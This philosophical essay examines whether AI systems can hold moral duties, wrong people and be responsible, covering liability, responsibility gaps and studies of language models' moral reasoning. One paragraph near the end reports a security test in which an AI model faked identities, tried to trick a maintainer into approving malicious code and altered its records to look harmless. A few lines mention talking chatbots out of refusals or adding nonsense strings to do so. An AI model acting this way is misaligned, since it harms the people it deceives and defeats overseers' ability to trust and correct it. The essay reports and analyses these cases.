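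On the Simple View, if the child understands too little to have duties, she isn't responsible for the threat, and on Otsuka and McMahan's account she isn't liable. If she does have a duty not to shoot, she may be very slightly responsible. The difference between very little responsibility and none seemed small when the question was about blame, but it could be decisive for liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan holds that if people can't share the burden of preventing a harm, the most responsible person should bear all of it, even if the difference in responsibility is slight. The babysitter isn't responsible for the threat at all, so it seems that a four-year-old would be liable to be killed if she were very slightly responsible, but would have the same protection as a bystander if she weren't responsible.

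It is hard to believe that whether the babysitter may defend himself could depend on a small difference in what the child understands. Someone who doubts this might prefer an account such as Thomson's or Quong's, on which he may defend himself whatever the child understands. Or they might say that slight responsibility makes an agent liable only to slight harm. McMahan himself treats liability as a matter of degree, but a babysitter with only one means of defence can't choose to inflict less harm.

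On the Complex View, the child may have a duty not to shoot and yet not be accountable for shooting. She may still be liable, because Otsuka and McMahan don't require accountability. The man who knows the moral rules but can't see why other people's pain matters is in control of himself when he picks up a knife, and he knows that knives are dangerous. Unless being "of sound mind" includes understanding why pain matters, he meets all of Otsuka's conditions. He could then be liable to defensive harm even if he could never be to blame. In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) discusses people who have some responsibility for a wrongful threat but not enough to be culpable. This category includes some people with cognitive impairments, and it might include this man.

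To explain why a person who falls on you doesn't wrong you, McMahan says that "moral responsibility is a precondition of wronging". This seems to threaten the Complex View, because if he meant accountability, a child who could not be accountable could not wrong her babysitter by shooting him, even if she had a duty not to. But he counts the careful driver as responsible, so he must mean something weaker. A defender of the Complex View can agree that only responsible agents wrong people, provided that the child is responsible in this weaker sense.

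Other accounts rely even less on responsibility. If Tadros is right, an enforceable duty to bear the harm is enough for liability, so blame isn't also required. Bowen and James Goodrich argue that an agent can be liable for acting impermissibly even if it doesn't threaten to violate anyone's rights, partly because it may be permissible to use force against someone who is hurting an animal, even if animals have no rights. If acting impermissibly is enough, an agent that can have duties but can't be responsible may be liable whenever it is about to break a duty.

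### If a machine has no duties, can it wrong anyone?

In a 2023 article on what she calls autonomised harming, the philosopher Linda Eggert describes a related problem about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, which can select whom to harm without a human making the decision. She thinks existing systems of this kind can't judge whether a harm is right or wrong and have no moral duties in any ordinary sense, a combination she calls Agency Without Duties.

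We usually think that your right not to be killed corresponds to a duty others have not to kill you, and that violating the right means breaking that duty. A self-driving car with no duties can't break one. If it runs over a pedestrian who has done nothing to lose his rights, how can we say that anyone has violated them?

Eggert accepts that when a machine kills someone, a human being will often have breached a duty. An engineer may have skipped a test, or a commander may have sent the weapon into a crowded street. But she is interested in machines that act so independently that nobody can trace the death to such a breach. She considers three ways of dealing with these cases.

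On the *Bad Luck Approach*, the pedestrian has suffered a misfortune, as if he had been struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert finds this inadequate because people who aren't liable to harm keep their rights, and she thinks those rights should still matter when someone hands a decision to a machine. She considers the death different both from being run over by a reckless driver and from being run over by a trolley that the wind has set in motion. Rights violations, unlike mere bad luck, also usually give people claims to compensation.

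A supporter of the Bad Luck Approach could reply that this assumes the pedestrian was wronged, which is the point in dispute. But McMahan's account suggests another answer, that the owner of the self-driving car violated the victim's right. The owner knowingly creates a small risk to other people, just as the careful driver does, and McMahan thinks the careful driver will violate the pedestrian's right if she hits him, though she is not to blame. If the same is true of the owner, there is no need to ask whether the car violated the victim's right. Quong could object that the owner, like the driver, need not be treating anyone as if they had no rights. The answer is also less convincing if the machine causes harm in a way nobody could have foreseen, since the owner would then resemble the man with the rigged phone.

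The *Thomsonian Approach* uses Thomson's idea that something can violate a right without exercising moral agency. This would let us say that the car violated the pedestrian's right, so the feature of Thomson's view that critics disliked would become an advantage. Eggert doubts that we can combine this idea with the view that moral requirements apply only to responsible agents. She thinks combining them would require a new category of moral agency, for things that can violate duties but can't meaningfully fulfil them.

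The best way to stop Thomson's theory from applying to boulders was to restrict it to moral agents. The theory then still applies to the falling man, because he is an ordinary person. But if the car can never have duties, the restriction excludes it along with the boulder. Anyone who drops the restriction to include the car must find another way to exclude the boulder.

Eggert's last suggestion, the *Moral Room Approach*, is that engineers design machines to act as though they had duties. The name comes from John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a room who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. In the moral version, the person in the room uses a rulebook to produce moral decisions. Engineers might likewise design an autonomous weapon that never fires at civilians, as if it knew they had a right not to be killed.

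Eggert objects that complying with a moral duty takes more than the right behaviour. She argues that the agent must deliberately do what morality requires, knowing that it could do otherwise, and that the machine lacks what she calls moral receptiveness, the capacity to recognise moral considerations and respond to them as such. This standard may be too demanding, since people can do their duty purely out of fear. A simpler objection to the approach is that if the weapon malfunctions and kills a civilian, it has stopped acting as though it had a duty, but it hasn't broken one, because it never had one. Good design might make such deaths rarer, but it wouldn't explain how the machine had wronged anybody.

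Eggert does not claim that these are the only possible responses, and the Complex View suggests another. Semler's "deontic moral agent" is less peculiar than the agent Eggert thinks the Thomsonian Approach needs, because it can keep its duties as well as break them. If a self-driving car were such an agent, it could wrong the pedestrian without being to blame for his death, a possibility that the Simple View rules out.

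## Can artificial agents hold duties?

When a grocery-delivery robot hits a man's knees, someone who says it should have stopped could mean three things. They could mean that the robot failed to follow its engineers' rule to stop when anything is within half a metre, that the firm failed in its duty to test the robot on crowded pavements, or that the robot wronged the man by breaking its own duty not to run into people. The robot can do moral wrong only if it has duties of its own.

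### Rules, makers' duties and a machine's own duties

An engineer can delete the half-metre rule in the next update, and the robot will no longer be bound by it. Nobody can cancel a duty that way, because a duty binds an agent whether or not the agent accepts it. A rule can also be immoral. If the firm programs its robots to block the path of anyone who owes it money, a robot that obeys will be helping to wrong people.

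Building good rules into a machine doesn't give it duties. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) describes a toaster with a light that warns you when it is too hot to touch. Its designers were thinking about safety, but the toaster turns on the light without knowing that this is a good thing to do. A robotic vacuum cleaner that steers around your feet is similar because, as Semler points out, it doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles.

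The makers' duties don't depend on whether the machine has any. Semler imagines a bank manager who puts a giraffe in charge of security. If the giraffe takes the money, only the manager has done wrong. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, takes a roughly similar approach, recommending that we see AI as the outcome of a political process among people with competing aims, and not as an ethical agent. But the makers' duties don't rule out the machine having duties of its own. A firm that knowingly hires a reckless driver breaks a duty, and the driver breaks another when he runs somebody over. Similarly, if a firm's robot ran over a pedestrian, knowing everything the firm owed him would not settle whether the robot owed him anything.

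### How much must a machine be able to do?

Formosa and colleagues explain that Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders would count some artificial systems as moral agents even if they can't deliberate about right and wrong. Semler's requirements for having duties are stricter. A robot would have to act intentionally and have moral concepts, and moral words in its program's design are not enough to give it those concepts. Semler discusses MedEthEx, a 2006 system that advised on medical dilemmas by weighing a duty to respect patients' choices against duties to help and not harm them. During its training, an ethicist had to enter how strongly each duty applied in each case. In a hospital room, the system could not have identified the relevant facts for itself.

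Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, sets a higher standard. She thinks that companies and states can have duties without being conscious, so she does not rule out machines for lacking consciousness. She does require what she calls reflexive autonomy. She thinks that a machine's acts would be its own only if it could evaluate and revise its program, and so act for reasons of its own. Until it can, the plans it carries out are those of its engineers and operators. The Phalanx, a naval weapon, can search for a target, track it and fire on it without human help, but it only reacts to its surroundings according to a program that people wrote. Erskine wrote that no machine yet met her standard, and took no side on whether one ever could.

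Reflexive autonomy is a plausible requirement for responsibility, but it seems too demanding as a requirement for having duties. Most people pick up the belief that stealing is wrong from their parents and never revise it. Erskine can say that they could revise it if they tried, but an eight-year-old who may not be able to do so still seems to have a duty not to steal a friend's bicycle.

Formosa and colleagues also think full autonomy requires an agent's values to be its own. They compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed the systems' "values" and the systems cannot critically revise them. The comparison is good, but it suggests that imposed values are compatible with duties. A man raised in a violent cult may have had no real say in what he values. We might blame him less for hitting a stranger, but it is hard to believe he had no duty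 to refrain.

A related objection applies to anything that people design. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that an artificial system could respond to moral reasons, but that most such systems would do so by moral deference, relying on somebody else's moral judgment, and so would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen thinks letting artificial agents evolve is more promising. But people who defer can have duties. If you take a friend's word that a joke is cruel, you have a duty not to tell it. So if Gudmunsen is right about deference, a designed machine might have duties without being responsible for breaking them, as the Complex View allows. Gudmunsen would not call it a moral agent, but only because the thesis defines moral agents as generally responsible for their actions.

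Moral receptiveness, in Eggert's sense, is even more demanding and has three components. An agent must be able to perceive the moral features of a situation, such as that the man on the pavement could be hurt. It must be able to reason about how those features interact, including in situations unlike any it has met. Eggert's example is seeing why it might be permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. The agent must also want to get moral decisions right and be troubled by the thought of getting them wrong.

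On the thin account of duties, an agent must perceive enough to know that an act is wrong, but it needn't reason well about dilemmas like the footbridge case. Caring about doing right can't be required either, since people who don't care at all still have duties. Eggert describes a full moral agent, and she leaves open when a machine's lack of receptiveness should stop us from handing decisions to it. That lack might matter a great deal for sentencing criminals but not at all for sorting recycling.

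### Does a language model act on purpose?

The most plausible candidates for holding duties at present are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train them to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Semler argued in January 2025 that no existing AI system had duties, because none had the beliefs, desires and intentions that intentional action requires. Most of her evidence came from models of the same generation as OpenAI's GPT-4, and a few early results came from o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

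Semler tests these systems against two theories of the mind. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we can explain what an alarm clock does by what people designed it to do, but to explain what a person does we usually have to mention her beliefs and desires. On the version of his view that Semler considers, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it helps explain its behaviour.

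She thinks this was not useful for the chatbots she examined. In twenty questions, a chatbot does not pick an object and stick to it as a person would, and if you ask it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object. Rewording a question could change what a chatbot appeared to believe, and users could talk it out of its refusals. A chatbot's design often explained its mistakes better than any beliefs would. For instance, language models were better at decoding a message when the answer was a common phrase, and better at putting words into alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order. We would expect this of a system that predicts text, because common phrases and alphabetical lists appear in text more often.

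On the other theory, mental states are internal representations of the world. Semler finds the evidence for these weak too. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often failed to work out that B is A. She also cites Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that when a chatbot says the best bananas grow in the tropics, all its evidence concerns how people use the word "banana", and no fact about the use of a word entails anything about bananas.

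The failures with codes and reversed sentences show what models could do at the time, but they are little evidence about the models of late 2026, which solve far harder problems. The banana argument is one of principle, so it would apply to any system that learned only from text, however capable. But evidence doesn't usually entail what it is evidence for. Muddy footprints in the hall are a good reason to think somebody came in from the garden, though they don't entail it. People write that bananas grow in the tropics largely because bananas do grow there, so what they write is evidence about bananas as well as about words.

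List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses a similar test to Semler's and is more open to artificial agency. He thinks that an agent has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative courses of action to choose from.
- Its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

List argues that a program whose individual calculations are deterministic may still have alternatives when we describe it as choosing between routes, because that description leaves out most of the detail that determines what happens next. He doesn't think that every program has free will. He would attribute choices to a system only if doing so gave a clearly better explanation of its behavior, and we can explain a thermostat or a simple chess computer well without doing so.

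Semler and List disagree about what happens as we learn more about how a system works. Semler observes that people explained the weather by the intentions of gods until they understood it better. She worries that, by the same reasoning, a machine might count as having a mind just because its makers couldn't explain it. List replies, in effect, that a detailed explanation need not replace a simpler one. Neuroscience doesn't stop us from explaining a vote by what the voter wanted. If a self-driving car fails to stop at a junction, "it took the road to be clear" may be a better answer than a list of millions of calculations.

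List seems right that both explanations can be true, but whether a particular system is better explained in terms of beliefs and goals is still mostly an empirical question. Semler could have been right about the chatbots of January 2025 and wrong about a later system that keeps to one plan through hours of work, because a stable goal would help explain much of what that system did. List aims to provide a test, not to show that current systems pass it.

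Formosa and colleagues reach a negative conclusion by a different argument. Their model of a basic agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. They say that AI systems rely on static data, can't learn from experience in real time, and pursue only objectives that somebody else has set. The first two objections concern the systems they considered, which included early versions of ChatGPT, and engineers might fix those limitations. The third applies to any machine people build, since they set its objectives. But a bacterium didn't choose its goal either, and a company whose founders set it up to run a single festival still has a duty to pay its suppliers.

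Memory matters more for some duties than for others. Semler notes that whatever a language model learned during a conversation was lost when a new one began. Such a system could hardly have a duty to keep a promise to remind you of something on Friday, but it might have a duty not to lie to you now. It is also unclear which entity would owe you the reminder. Semler considers the suggestion that each conversation involves a new agent with its own beliefs, but finds it implausible that a prompt could turn something that is not an agent into one. She thinks a chatbot developed for a particular purpose is a better candidate than the underlying model. List takes the agent to be the whole system that makes the choices, not the computer that runs it.

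### Is moral cognition more than duties need?

List thinks that responsibility requires moral cognition as well as free will. Great apes probably have free will in his sense, but they largely lack moral cognition. This looks like a Complex View, with moral cognition as the further condition. But apes may also lack something that duties require, since hardly anyone thinks that chimpanzees have moral duties.

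List doesn't spell out what moral cognition involves. If it means having moral concepts and being able to apply them to one's own choices, it is part of what Semler requires for duties. A machine with moral cognition and free will could then have duties, and if nothing else were necessary, it could also be responsible for breaking them. That would be a Simple View. If moral cognition includes understanding *why* acts are wrong, a machine might know enough about morality to have duties but not enough to be responsible. List's distinction between free will and responsibility is compatible with either view.

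Dai's main objection to treating language models as moral agents also counts against duties as much as responsibility. She applies the three conditions for responsibility from List and Pettit's *Group Agency*. She allows that a language model might face a choice between better and worse answers, and might be able to judge which is better. But she doubts that it has the required control, because a system that can represent a moral judgment may still be unable to act on it. If "ought" implies "can", a system that can't act on its judgments also has no duty to do what they recommend.

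### Do models respond to moral reasons?

Semler also has doubts about machines' moral abilities, which she treats separately from whether they act at all. Chatbot developers commonly ask people to rank a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce answers people would rank highly. Semler argues that a model trained this way conforms to moral reasons without acting for them. If people had ranked sexist answers highly, the model would have given sexist answers. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

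This argument would apply to much more capable models if developers trained them in the same way. But if the adults around you had praised you for cruelty, you might have grown up cruel, and it doesn't follow that you are kind only to be praised. Semler answers that children later develop the ability to reflect critically on moral principles, and she doubts that this kind of training can produce that ability. We can't settle what a trained model can do just by describing its training. The man in her example would presumably tell the joke in a room full of men, so a good test of a model would change the audience or the wording of the question and keep the moral facts the same.

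*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of whether models' moral verdicts stay the same after changes to how a dilemma is told. It used 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Superficial changes to the text reversed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts. That is hardly more than chance variation, since 4 to 13 per cent of verdicts changed when the models were given the same text again. But telling the same conflict from a different point of view reversed 24.3 per cent. The unstable verdicts were mostly about morally ambiguous dilemmas.

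The first result is evidence that models react to more than the surface of a text. The second is harder to interpret. Models seem to treat the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social situation, and sometimes it is one, since people tend to leave out the worst of what they did. A reader might reasonably judge a confession differently from a neutral report of the same events. Still, nearly a quarter is a lot of verdicts to change for this reason.

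*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added 60 emotionally charged pictures and stories to existing moral tests. They had nothing to do with the moral questions, but in some cases they shifted models' judgments by 30 per cent or more, even when the right answer was clear. If an irrelevant picture can change whether a model classifies an obvious wrong as wrong, it is doubtful that the model knows it is wrong. However, the paper points out that psychologists have found similar effects in people, whose moral judgments can depend on background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls. Nobody concludes from this that people have no duties, so the size and frequency of the effect matter more than its existence.

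The reasons models give for their choices are weaker evidence of moral reasoning than they seem. Semler describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students on a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's stages of moral development. She suspected that it had picked up this style of reasoning from its training data. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) supports her suspicion. Nearly all of the 13 models it examined used the language of Kohlberg's highest stages, regardless of their size or the dilemma. Some gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose.

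*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that other researchers have been too pessimistic about models' moral reasoning. Leading models wrote marking guides for moral analyses of particular cases, listing what a good analysis should mention, and their guides included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in guides that people had written for the same cases. So models can usually identify what matters morally when asked. But a person can list every reason against lying and still lie, and Semler would want to know whether models notice these considerations during other tasks, such as writing a program for somebody who hasn't mentioned ethics.

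*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the danger of mistaking imitation for real moral reasoning. A model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without having any stable moral commitments. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have read moral categories off models' internal activity, which suggests that models have something like moral concepts. But the paper also cites evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking, as someone without stable commitments might.

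*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) says that current methods of looking inside models can't confirm that a verdict rests on morally relevant considerations. We also can't rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because the model may give a respectable argument for a conclusion that came from a bias in the question.

The mixed results of all these tests may mean that a model recognises a wrong in some situations and misses it in others. A child who refuses to hit other children at home, but doesn't see that hitting them at school is also wrong, only partly understands why she shouldn't hit. If some models are like this, they might have duties only in the kinds of situation where they can recognise a wrong.

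### What good behaviour can't show

How often a machine does harm doesn't show whether it has duties, because a harmless machine might have none, like a fence, and a harmful one might have duties and break them, as burglars do. Behaviour is useful evidence about duties mainly when it shows what the machine can recognise and whether it can act accordingly. An unexpected refusal in an unfamiliar situation may therefore be better evidence than a thousand correct answers to familiar questions.

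How we interpret the evidence also depends on what we think moral competence requires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current models don't have it. That may well be true, but because this definition includes responsibility, failing to meet it would show that a model has no duties only if the Simple View is correct. If Himma is right that duties require consciousness, good behaviour could show that a machine has duties only if behaviour could also show that the machine is conscious.

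Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to poison a neighbour's dog. The chatbot refuses, says that this would be cruel, and keeps refusing when he rewords the request or claims to be a vet. On the thin account, the chatbot has a duty to refuse if it knows that helping would be wrong and is able to refuse. Semler would deny that it knows anything. Someone who accepts List's test could say that it does, if its goals and beliefs best explain what it did. On the thick account, the chatbot must also be able to see what is bad about a dog's suffering and refuse for that reason, and none of the experiments so far shows that a model can do this.

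Now suppose he keeps arguing and the chatbot eventually gives him the recipe. That wouldn't show that it had no duty, because people sometimes let others talk them into things they know are wrong. But if he could have got the same result by adding a meaningless string of characters to his first message, the comparison with persuasion would be much weaker. The string would be more like a drug slipped into someone's drink, and we might doubt that the chatbot was able to refuse at all.

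## Could an artificial agent be held to account for the harm it causes?

Suppose a firm builds a delivery robot that has duties. It knows that knocking people over is wrong, and it can stop whenever somebody is in its way. One evening it is running late and drives into a plasterer to save a few seconds. He breaks his wrist and can't work for six weeks. The firm had tested the robot for months on busy pavements, where it had always waited for people to move.

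The robot had a duty and broke it, so on both the Simple View and the Complex View it wronged the plasterer. On the Simple View, a robot that can have duties can also be responsible for the harm it does. This one knew what would happen and nobody threatened it, so it has no excuse and is to blame. The plasterer may resent it as he would a courier who did the same thing. On the Complex View, the robot may lack something else that responsibility requires, such as an understanding of why injuries matter. In that case it isn't a fair target for blame, even though it wronged him. The firm isn't to blame either, unless somebody there was careless.

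The two views differ less about who should put things right, because the person who repairs a harm need not be the person to blame for it. If your dog gets through a sound fence and digs up your neighbour's vegetables, you should probably replace them, though neither you nor the dog is to blame. On either view, the firm may owe the plasterer six weeks' wages, because it put the robot on the pavement and makes money from it. The robot could also have duties after the collision, perhaps to call an ambulance and wait with the plasterer. If it drove off instead, it would wrong him a second time, and on the Complex View there might again be nobody to blame.

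The person harmed may want more than money. On the Simple View, he can demand that the robot admit what it did and apologise. On the Complex View, nobody can give him quite that apology. The firm can say it is sorry about what happened, but that isn't the same as admitting to having done it.

### Who answers for a machine that learns?

Much of the philosophical debate is about machines that may have no duties at all. In a 2004 article that List quotes, Andreas Matthias observed that we traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what the machine does. But they may be unable, even in principle, to predict how a machine that learns will behave, and Matthias concluded that we can't hold them responsible in that case. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he expected society to face a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine does harm and nobody is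 responsible.

Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article on military robots that the more independently a weapon acts, the less we can properly blame its designers or the officer who ordered its use. He doesn't think we can blame the weapon instead. If we held the officer responsible for whatever the weapon did, the officer would sometimes be responsible for acts he couldn't control. Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is unfair either to the officer or to the people they might kill.

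Failing to find the culprit does not create a responsibility gap. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of stepping in chewing gum on a city street. Whoever dropped it is responsible, even if you never find out who it was. The chapter also distinguishes gaps from cases with many culprits, such as the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes too. According to the chapter, several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each one had.

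List uses the same disaster to illustrate a gap. An inquiry found that the whole company was sloppy about safety, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the loss of life, and they did not treat the company as a responsible agent. So for List, a gap can be a shortfall of responsibility as well as a complete absence of it. Counting shortfalls makes gaps easier to find, but it assumes we know how much responsibility a harm calls for. If a driver has a heart attack without warning and kills five pedestrians, the harm is terrible, but we don't usually think there is a shortfall of responsibility.

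### When is a gap genuine?

List adapts a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, which is roughly this:

A responsibility gap occurs when a merely minimal agent does something that a normal human being would have been responsible for doing, and nobody else is fully responsible for it.

By this definition, animals cause responsibility gaps. If a fox kills your hens, nobody is responsible, though a neighbour who killed them would be. Himmelreich accepts this result, and List adds that not all gaps are equally worrying.

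Semler starts from a similar definition but thinks that cases like the fox contain no genuine gap. The fox did nothing wrong, so there is no wrong for anyone to be responsible for. She thinks there is a genuine gap only if the harm comes from a deontic moral agent that can't be responsible. She imagines an official who puts a child, or a person with psychopathy, in charge of distributing welfare benefits. If the benefits go to the wrong people, the official clearly acted wrongly by making the appointment. But the unfair distribution is a second wrong, and on Semler's view nobody is responsible for it. Something similar could happen if a large team of programmers created and released a machine with duties but no capacity for responsibility.

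If Semler was right that no AI system had duties in January 2025, then none had left a genuine responsibility gap by then. She still argues elsewhere in her thesis that it is wrong for people to delegate moral decisions to AI systems, even if the systems' answers are reliable, because doing so turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour.

If Semler has described genuine gaps correctly, whether machines could cause them depends on whether the Simple View or the Complex View is right. On the Simple View, anything that can do wrong can be responsible, so no machine could leave this kind of gap. A robot might do wrong and have an excuse, as Kanav did when he stole the dog under threat, but people already do wrong with excuses. Someone who holds the Simple View can still accept that machines cause gaps in Matthias's sense, because he was concerned with harm, not with wrongdoing by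 machines.

The plasterer might care more about Matthias's sense than Semler's. If the robot that hit him had no duties, Semler would say that the robot did no wrong, and so there is nothing for which someone ought to be responsible. The plasterer could reply that he wants to know who is responsible for the injury to his wrist, not whom to blame for a wrong by the robot. We don't ask this when the wind knocks somebody over, and the difference seems to be that people chose to put the robot there, so it is natural to look for responsibility among those people.

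### Many people who owe an answer

Matthias and Sparrow think that people can't be responsible for what a machine does if they can't control it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* replies with the case of a driver who has epilepsy. She has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but she knew she might have one and chose to drive anyway, so she is responsible. Similarly, the chapter argues, the owner of a self-driving car doesn't know when or where it will crash, but she knows, or should know, that it could hit a cyclist.

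The example shows that we can be responsible for events we can't control when they happen. But we blame the driver with epilepsy mainly because the risk she took was unreasonable. Someone who sends out a robot that is safer than any human courier takes a smaller risk for a better reason. If the robot hits somebody, she is more like McMahan's careful driver. That driver is responsible in a sense that may matter for self-defence, but nobody would resent the driver for the harm.

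The chapter concedes that there may be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm. How often this happens depends on how much detail people must be able to foresee. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a cyber-security test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. While pursuing its assigned goal, the model created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Perhaps nobody could have predicted these particular steps, but theorists had warned since at least 2008 that capable systems might adopt new goals as a means to the ones people gave them. Each published incident also makes it harder for the next developer to say that nobody could have known.

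Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. He focuses on answerability, which he thinks can be strict, meaning that it requires no fault. On his account, you are answerable for a harm if you caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think the driver callous if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the child's parents have a right to ask the driver for an explanation and that he must give one, even if he can say only that he did his best and failed.

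Kiener finds support for this in the work of the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but don't take them, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. Similarly, the lorry driver had an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians. He can't bring the child back, but he can still show the parents that he takes the obligation seriously, partly by answering their questions.

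With AI, many people may owe such an answer. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but the car occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He agrees with Michael Zimmerman that one person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer, but is still answerable.

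By this standard, the plasterer can ask the robot's engineers, its testers and the firm's managers to explain themselves. But possibly none of them is to blame, so there may still be a gap in accountability. Kiener replies that a gap requires a need for responsibility as well as a lack of it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. He doubts that we would also need blame if we had a fair system for making people answer to victims, except when somebody's answers revealed that she was at fault.

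This reply is more convincing about the lorry driver than about the robot. The lorry driver's case involves no wrongdoing, so an explanation may be all that the parents can reasonably demand. But the robot knew that it shouldn't drive into people. If a courier had done this, his manager's account of how carefully she had trained him would not replace an answer from the courier himself. Kiener's proposal therefore works best for machines that have no duties, and on Semler's account those machines leave no genuine gap.

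With so many people answerable, we can't make all of them answer, and Kiener thinks it would be unjust to pick out a few. He proposes that somebody volunteer. He and David Enoch have both argued that people can make themselves responsible for something just by declaring that they are. Critics object that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now answers that it doesn't have to, because the volunteer was already answerable. By coming forward, she allows others to hold her to account without treating her unfairly.

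If the head of the firm visited the plasterer and took responsibility in this way, the plasterer would at least have somebody to talk to. But *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) describes a stricter view, held by Elinor Mason, that we can take responsibility for acts we don't fully control, such as those that come from hidden biases, only if they are our own. On this view, the head of the firm could not take responsibility for the collision, because she did not knock the plasterer over. Taking responsibility voluntarily also depends on goodwill, and the firms that care least about the people they injure are the least likely to do so.

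### Would it matter if nobody were to blame?

Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame and that responsibility gaps therefore exist, but doesn't think these gaps threaten much of value. On this view, our practices of blame and punishment are deeply flawed anyway, and machines don't endanger what we ought to care about, such as responsible behaviour and less harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* reaches a similar conclusion by considering two purposes of punishment. One is to prevent a recurrence, which a programmer can sometimes do by correcting the system. The other is to affirm the victim's dignity. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, the chapter suggests, a funeral can affirm his value even if there is nobody to punish.

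The point about prevention is good. The firm can change every robot of the same model overnight so that it waits for people to move, whereas blaming one courier does little to improve the others. The point about dignity is weaker. People also hold funerals for those who die in earthquakes, so a funeral doesn't acknowledge that anyone wronged the soldier. This may not matter if the weapon couldn't do wrong. But if it had a duty not to kill him, the funeral leaves that wrong unacknowledged. A public finding that the weapon wronged him would do more to acknowledge it, and wouldn't require anyone to be to blame.

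### Holding a machine responsible, or managing it

Suppose the plasterer tells the robot that he can't earn a living with a broken wrist. It recognises that this was a reason to wait for him, and from then on it waits for people. He has treated it much as he might treat a courier. If an engineer lowers its top speed instead, she has treated it as she might treat a machine with faulty brakes. Philip Pettit calls agents *conversable* if we can challenge their actions with reasons and get reasons back. List thinks a fully moral machine would have to be conversable, and the idea is also a useful test of whether a proposal treats a machine as responsible or only tries to control it.

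The philosopher Daniel Tigard starts from how we actually respond to agents. According to Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Tigard argues that an artificial agent can be responsible in one of Shoemaker's three senses without the other two. A robot that judges punctuality more important than other people's safety might be answerable for that judgment, even if it lacks the capacity for the regard that accountability requires.

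This holds the machine responsible, provided we are asking for its reasons and not just searching its records for a fault. But if the robot can't have regard for the plasterer, he can't fairly resent it, though he may still ask it to justify itself. Someone who holds the Complex View can accept all this. To support the Simple View with Tigard's approach, we would have to show that any machine that can have duties can also have regard for others.

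Gogoshin proposed a much lower standard in 2021. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match, and his friend resents him. According to Gogoshin, the resentment gives the man another reason to keep his promises, because being resented is unpleasant, but it isn't what made breaking this one wrong. We can't see people's motives, so our practices mostly reward and punish behaviour, and we accept people as responsible if they can reliably follow moral rules. A robot that can reliably follow them should then count as responsible too, and as a member of the moral community.

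We can't see motives, but we try to find out about them. If the friend learns that the man missed the move because his mother was ill, the resentment should disappear, though the man's behaviour was the same. Gogoshin's standard also has an odd result for habitual wrongdoers. Under this standard, agents are responsible because they can reliably follow moral norms, but Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break those norms lack that capacity. A man who has cheated everyone he has dealt with for thirty years would then not be responsible for cheating them.

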